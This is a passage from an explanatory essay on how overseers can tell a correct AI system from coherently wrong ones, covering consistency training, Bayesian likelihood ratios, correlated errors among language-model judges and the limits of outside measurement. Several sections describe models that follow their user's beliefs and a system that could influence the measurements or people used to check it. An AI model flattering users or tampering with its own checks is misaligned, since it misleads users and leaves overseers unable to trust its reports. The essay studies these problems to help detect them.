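But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly tripled its accuracy on a test where it started at 6%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that a question's own label hardly affects how the model answers it. Training adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the sum to the same weights, and a question's own share accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update made correct answers more likely on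 82% of them.

The wrong labels did little damage because their errors pushed the model in unrelated directions. Over B questions, a shared signal grows in proportion to B and unrelated errors in proportion to √B, so 100 questions multiply the signal by 100 and the errors by 10. Wilson and colleagues could reverse 30% of the correct rewards at random without changing the direction of the update. When they reversed the same fraction by a common rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the direction was lost. They expect training on majority answers to fail where errors are shared, such as on widely held misconceptions. Even on maths, where errors were not shared, a model trained on correct answers ended ahead of one trained on majority answers.

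Their explanation suggests that if a model has a drug's half-life wrong, the error would survive training for consistency. Other maths problems teach a model to calculate, which helps it with the problem it got wrong. But questions about other drugs contain no information about this drug, and the model's answers about this drug all err in the same direction.

The length of training also matters. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work in which accuracy rose at first, then collapsed once the model had learned to exploit its own labels. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 2024 AIME problems. The model's answers came to agree with each other much faster than under training on correct answers, but they did not become more accurate. But Wang and colleagues saw accuracy on those problems rise from 12.2% to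 20.0% with the instruction-tuned version of the model, so the outcome also depends on details of the set-up.

### Selecting a false picture or creating one

Training for consistency did not give a model a new coherent false picture in any of these experiments. ICM chose the 12-hour half-life because the model already assigned it the highest probability, and the methods Canavan and colleagues tested found political leaning because the model already represented it. Rewarding majority answers changes the model, but mostly by strengthening answers it already gave.

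Training for consistency can still turn a model that fails its probes into one that passes. A handbook model with the correct value for one in ten of the quantities related to the half-life would almost certainly fail a battery of twenty probes. Training would tend to remove the contradictions by replacing the correct values with ones that fit the misprinted half-life of 12 hours. If nine in ten values had been correct, the same training would probably have removed the misprint. Training for consistency therefore makes a coherent false picture less likely in subjects the model mostly has right and more likely in those it mostly has wrong.

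The effect of consistency training on a model that adopts its user's worldview depends on which answers developers compare. As the professor's remark shows, a search for consistent labels can settle on agreement with somebody in the prompt. Training a model to give the same answer with and without the user's opinion discourages this. The evidence on human simulators is mixed. People who guessed the sex of blog authors were right about 60% of the time, so a model that reported what people would conclude should have scored about 60%. After ICM, the model scored 80%, which is evidence that it was not simulating human judgment on that task. ICM also avoids the graders' mistakes that would reward a human simulator. But few people hold firm beliefs about who wrote a blog post, and Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

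A model that marks every liberal answer as correct behaves much as if it were answering in the role of a liberal. This result makes it somewhat more likely that the model is playing such a role, though nobody checked whether it kept to the role in other answers.

The sun poems are the closest evidence on mismatched concepts. The overseers conveyed their meaning only through the words "better poem", and the model applied its own idea of a good poem. The model that uses "how much drug is left" to mean the strength of the effect could keep that meaning throughout ICM, as long as the conflict count included only logical rules. If the overseers added the rule that the levels from two doses add up, the model's answers would conflict, and those conflicts would count against its labels in the search. The search might then arrive at labels that match the amount in the blood, or at labels based on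 a 12-hour half-life, which also obeys the addition rule.

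## Choosing observations that tell the wrong models from a correct one

An overseer who receives a new AI system doesn't know whether it has learned a misprint, follows its user, plays a role, means something else by its words, or is simply correct. The overseer can only give each possibility a probability and look for observations that change those probabilities. Bayes' rule says by how much:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | correct) / P(observation | wrong).

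The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. If an observation is equally probable whether the system is correct or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

### What a pass and a measurement are worth

Suppose the system answers questions about a class of drugs. Before any test, the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is correct, a 30% chance that it is incoherent, and a 5% chance for each of the four coherent ways of being wrong. Every coherent system has a 95% chance of passing all the consistency probes, and an incoherent one has a 10% chance. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how common such systems are.

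The probability of a pass is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.695. After a pass, the probability that the system is correct is 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.695, or about 68%.

The overseer then picks a question about one of the drugs and has a laboratory measure the answer. The measurement agrees with a correct system 95% of the time, because laboratories sometimes make mistakes. It agrees with a system that has a false picture of these drugs only 10% of the time. It agrees with each of the other wrong systems 50% of the time, because they are often right by luck. For example, the system that copies the overseer's beliefs may copy a correct one, or the old handbook may have been right about this drug.

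| Kind of system | Before any test | After a pass | After a pass and a matching measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 68% | 83% |
| Has a false picture of the domain | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Follows its user | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Answers inside a frame | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Means something else | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Incoherent | 30% | 4% | 3% |

The pass only made the incoherent system less likely. It left the odds of a correct system against the four coherent wrong ones at 0.5 to 0.2, or 2.5 to 1. A much longer battery of the same kind might rule out incoherent systems completely, but it could not raise the probability of a correct system above 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The measurement raised the odds to about 6 to 1.

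If the measurement had disagreed with the system, the probability that the system was correct would have fallen from 68% to 16%. A false picture of the domain would have become the most probable explanation, but only at 28%, so the overseer would have known that something was probably wrong but not what it was.

The results depend heavily on the starting probabilities. An overseer who begins with 30% for a correct system and 10% for each coherent wrong one reaches only 41% after the same pass, and 62% after the same matching measurement. Two overseers who disagree about how common coherent wrong systems are will still disagree after any number of passes, but measurements will gradually bring their estimates closer.

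### From an error to its cause

In the running example, the drug's half-life is 6 hours, but all four systems answer 12 hours. Five observations affect them differently. In the table, the publisher's instruction creates the role, the drug lowers blood pressure in proportion to the square root of its concentration, and every system knows this rule. Each row is a separate case, so the handbooks contain the misprint only in the top row.

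| System | Blood sample 12 hours after 400 mg (result: 2.5 mg/l) | Change to a user who believes 6 hours | New conversation without the instruction | Fall in blood pressure after 12 hours (result: 10 points) | Second language model, asked only for the half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a misprint | Predicted 5 mg/l | Still 12 hours | Still 12 hours | Predicted 14.1 points | 12 hours, from the same handbooks |
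| Follows its user | Predicted 5 mg/l | 6 hours | 6 hours | Predicted 14.1 points | 6 hours |
| Plays the handbook author | Predicted 5 mg/l | Still 12 hours | 6 hours | Predicted 14.1 points | 6 hours |
| Means the drug's effect | Predicted 5 mg/l | Still 12 hours | Still 12 hours | Predicted 10 points | 6 hours |

The blood sample refutes all four systems in the same way, so it gives no information about the cause of the error. The overseers need to know the cause to repair the system, because retraining on corrected handbooks would not fix a system that follows its user.

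Information theory helps to choose the next observation. Picking one of four equally probable explanations takes two bits of information, and an observation with two possible results supplies at most one. A new conversation supplies the full bit because it changes the answers of two systems and leaves the other two at 12 hours. The change of user, the measurement of effect and the second model each separate one system from the other three, so each supplies −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits on average.

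The overseers therefore need only two observations after the blood sample. They should first start a new conversation without the instruction. If the answer changes to 6 hours, they restore the instruction and change the user to tell the system that follows its user from the one that plays a role. If the answer stays at 12, they compare the predicted and measured blood pressure to tell the misprint from the unusual meaning.

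Real cases can be harder to tell apart. A role that comes from fine-tuning persists in new conversations, so the overseers would mistake it for a misprint unless they also asked about drugs that laboratories have remeasured since 1968. A human simulator whose overseers all believe the figure is 12 hours gives that answer to every user in every conversation. If it learned from patients' charts, it also predicts the blood pressure correctly, as does the system whose answer refers to the drug's effect. The question about a second dose separates these two, because only the simulator's figures are consistent with each other.

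### How many features look like truth?

Blood samples are slow and expensive, so it matters how much outside evidence the overseers need. Collin Burns, one of the inventors of contrast-consistent search, argued in 2022 that overseers may need very little if they can look inside the model.

Burns expected a language model to represent only a few features that behave like truth, because few would help it predict text. Information about whether a statement is true helps with prediction, and so does information about whether people would call it true. Information about whether Bill Gates in particular would agree seldom helps, unless the text mentions him. Researchers could find the few candidate features one at a time by repeating the search, each time requiring a feature that is not correlated with those already found. Choosing among N candidates would then take log₂ N bits of information.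 Burns guessed that one to three bits would be enough and thought that even ten, or 1,024 candidates, would make little difference.

He also suggested a way to make part of this choice without any measurement. On questions too hard for any human, the feature for what people would say should stay close to 50%, while the feature for what a very capable model believes should give a confident answer. This works when people know that they don't know the answer, but the pharmacologists who trust the misprint are sure that the half-life is 12 hours, so both features would give confident answers about this drug.

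Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise that the candidates are few, because the beliefs of many groups and individuals help a model predict text. Their experiments also suggest that the feature a search finds depends on details that shouldn't matter. On a test built from common misconceptions, the searches without labels did poorly on the language model Chinchilla with a plain prompt. They did better when the prompt asked for literal answers, with or without a fictional professor giving them. If the searches had found the model's stored knowledge, this instruction should have made no difference. The differences between prompts were less systematic in other models.

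Neither side has counted the features, but the number of bits needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, and a million candidates would take only 20. This assumes that each measurement rules out half of the remaining candidates, but some candidates almost never disagree. Suppose one feature tracks the truth about drugs, another tracks what pharmacologists believe, and the two differ on 3 questions in 1,000. A hundred randomly chosen measurements would have only a 26% chance of including a question on which they differ. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,000 measurements.

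Burns's approach would help here, because researchers who had both features could compare them directly and measure the answer only to a question where they differ, so one blood sample would be enough. The main difficulty is knowing whether the search has found all the candidates, because researchers can't compare features they haven't found.

The approach also requires the model to contain the correct answer. A system that learned only from misprinted handbooks doesn't contain it, so none of its features will give the right answer, however few there are.

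### A second model as a witness

Asking another language model takes almost no effort, and if the two models disagree, at least one is wrong. It is much harder to judge how much their agreement supports the answer.

Suppose the second model would give the same answer as the first 95% of the time if that answer is correct, and would hit on the same wrong answer by chance 5% of the time. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. But if both models learned the half-life from the same misprinted handbooks, the second model agrees about 95% of the time even when the answer is wrong, and the ratio is 1. The overseers usually can't tell which case they are in. If q is the probability that the models share a source for the error, the ratio is

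0.95 / (0.95q + 0.05(1 − q)).

This is 6.8 when q is 10% and 1.9 when q is 50%, so even a small chance of a shared source removes much of the value of agreement.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Picking at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared each of 130 models only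 with models of similar ability from other developers, and also found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose.

Comparing models' shared errors with random picking can overstate how much the models have in common, because a good exam question has a tempting wrong option that can mislead even unrelated models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, partly allowed for this by reshuffling the models' own wrong answers, which preserves any preference for a certain letter. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models chose the same wrong option on 50 to 71% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 27 to 38% for the reshuffled answers. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and the one with the largest Claude model could be due to chance. Ding also notes that some questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in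 the key. On those questions, models counted as sharing an error may be right.

These figures look much worse than the 9.6% that *Too Consistent to Detect* reported for two models, but that study counted every question that one model consistently got wrong, including those the other model answered correctly.

Recent models are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The study converts such a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones,

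n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases and both are right in 84.6%, so an answer they agree on is wrong less than 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases and both are right in 88.8%, so an agreed answer is wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 8% for one judge alone.

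None of these studies isolates the effect of shared training texts, an obvious explanation for shared errors and one that Ding names. Hossain and colleagues tested another possible cause by training three small models further with reinforcement learning on preferences. This slightly lowered the correlation between the models' errors, so such training alone does not seem to make models err together. Adjusting for how difficult each pair was for weaker models also made little difference.

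#### When agreement works

Other models' answers help identify correct solutions more in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then chose among them using either Qwen's own most common answer or the most common answer from four models, made by different companies, that solved the problem separately. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, using the four models' answer instead of Qwen's raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, the highest that any choice among the 12 solutions could have achieved. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be due to chance.

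Liu explains the difference with the idea of an attractor, a wrong answer to which several models are drawn. Let s be the probability that a model which is wrong gives this answer. The probability that M models all agree on the same wrong answer is then

sᴹ × P(all M models are wrong).

The competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers scatter and s is small. All four models agreed on the same wrong answer on none of these problems, 3% of the science questions, and 14% of the questions in a broad test of knowledge. When four models are all wrong, they agree on the same answer about 6% of the time if s is 0.5 and 66% of the time if s is 0.9. If every handbook contains the same misprint, s is close to 1 for that half-life, and adding more models hardly helps.

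Law looks more like the drug than like mathematics. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question about Colombian law wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not show which one. The vote weighted the weaker models and the best one equally, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

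#### Choosing the witness

The overseers could look for a second model that differs from the first as much as possible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to measure the difference from ordinary text. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the models with

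(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where C is the length of a text after a computer program has compressed it, and xy is one model's response followed by the other's. If the two responses have many patterns in common, the program can reuse them and the joint text becomes short. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the difference that merely reflects which characters each model uses.

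Tieman and Markou compared the result with the models' errors on ten unrelated tests. Their measure of shared wrong answers is 0 when two models share as many as expected from their error rates and from how often other models chose each wrong option, and its maximum is 1. The measure fell from 0.167 for the most similar fifth of the pairs to 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Differences in the meaning of the responses barely predicted shared errors, with values of 0.141 for the most similar fifth and 0.139 for the least similar. The result could help overseers choose a second model whose errors are more independent of the first's. However, even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected, and Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing such pairs improves decisions.

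Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. But a weak model's errors can be uncorrelated with a strong model's because many of them are careless, and the judgments of such a model are limited evidence of the right answer. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, which was better than the six frontier models alone (90.0%) but worse than the best three (93.3%).

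For the half-life, the overseers need a model with a different source of information, such as one trained on laboratory records instead of handbooks. They can also use a second model mainly to find questions on which the two disagree, and send those to the laboratory. Disagreements are just as informative when the models share a misprint, although agreement is then almost no evidence that they are right. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate which mistakes the models share, so the overseers need some outside observations even to judge how far to trust the models.

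### Where outside observations run out

Some outcomes come too late to show whether the model is right when people need to know. If the model predicts that ten years of treatment will not harm the kidneys, patients need to know now whether that is true. The overseers can measure something that changes earlier, such as how well the kidneys filter after six months, but early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a sign of danger. A large trial then found that patients who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

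A better reply is to test the method on the past. Developers can train a model only on texts from before 2016, ask it about outcomes ten years ahead, and compare its answers with what happened. Within weeks, they can learn how reliable such a model is at ten-year forecasts. Strictly, the result applies only to that model, and a newer one may have different faults, but the result is much better evidence than passing consistency probes.

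**Measurements that the system can influence.** A system that controls the camera in the vault can make a missing diamond look safe. A system can also influence a measurement without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose the drug model runs an infusion pump that keeps adjusting its rate until a sensor reads 10 mg per litre. The model predicts a level of 10, and the reading will match whatever half-life the model assumes. To find the error, the overseers would have to check the pump's rate, which settles at 46 mg an hour instead of the 23 that a half-life of 12 hours implies.

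The natural remedy is to keep the system from influencing the measurement. The overseers record its prediction, choose at random which patients to test, and send the samples under code numbers to a laboratory that the system cannot contact. Showing that a laboratory had no contact with the system is usually easier than showing that the system's answers are true. A very capable system might still influence the people who choose the tests or interpret the results, and random selection limits this only if those people follow it.

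**Domains that no instrument can measure directly.** Nobody can observe whether a suspect who stayed in jail would have offended if released. A court could learn the offending rate for a group of borderline suspects by releasing some of them at random, but it still wouldn't know what any one jailed suspect would have done. Indirect evidence has also answered questions that seemed permanently unanswerable. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never know. About 25 years later, chemists and physicists began to determine it from the stars' light.

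There is no agreed way to measure whether an animal is conscious or whether an action is right, and people disagree about what would count as evidence. Overseers can still check the factual claims behind a system's answer, such as whether the animal avoids injuries. If the step from those facts to the answer is still disputed, they can at least avoid treating the system's coherence as a substitute for the missing evidence, since a system with the opposite view could be just as coherent.

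**Extrapolation from questions that people can check.** Suppose the overseers check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is probably lower. But this estimate applies only to the kinds of questions they sampled. A human simulator could be right about everything that people can check and wrong about everything else, and no number of such checks would reveal this. Farquhar and colleagues point to the same weakness in methods that use human labels, which must be accurate even when the model knows more than the people who write them.

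The overseers can't check answers beyond the limit of their knowledge, but they can set an artificial limit below it and check what the system does past that. They hide the answers to the hardest questions they can check, train the system with graders who don't know those answers, and see whether it answers those questions correctly. They repeat this with graders who know less and graders who know more. If the system stays correct beyond every artificial limit, they can reasonably expect it to stay correct beyond the real one. The results from the quirky models are somewhat encouraging, since classifiers trained on easy questions still worked fairly well on hard ones.

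This is still an inference from cases people could check to cases they can't. A system might have a false picture only of subjects that no human understands, and no artificial limit would include those subjects. The inference is strongest when the hidden questions differ from the real ones only in who knows the answer, so the overseers should choose hidden questions from the same field and, where possible, later measure the answers to a few of the real ones.
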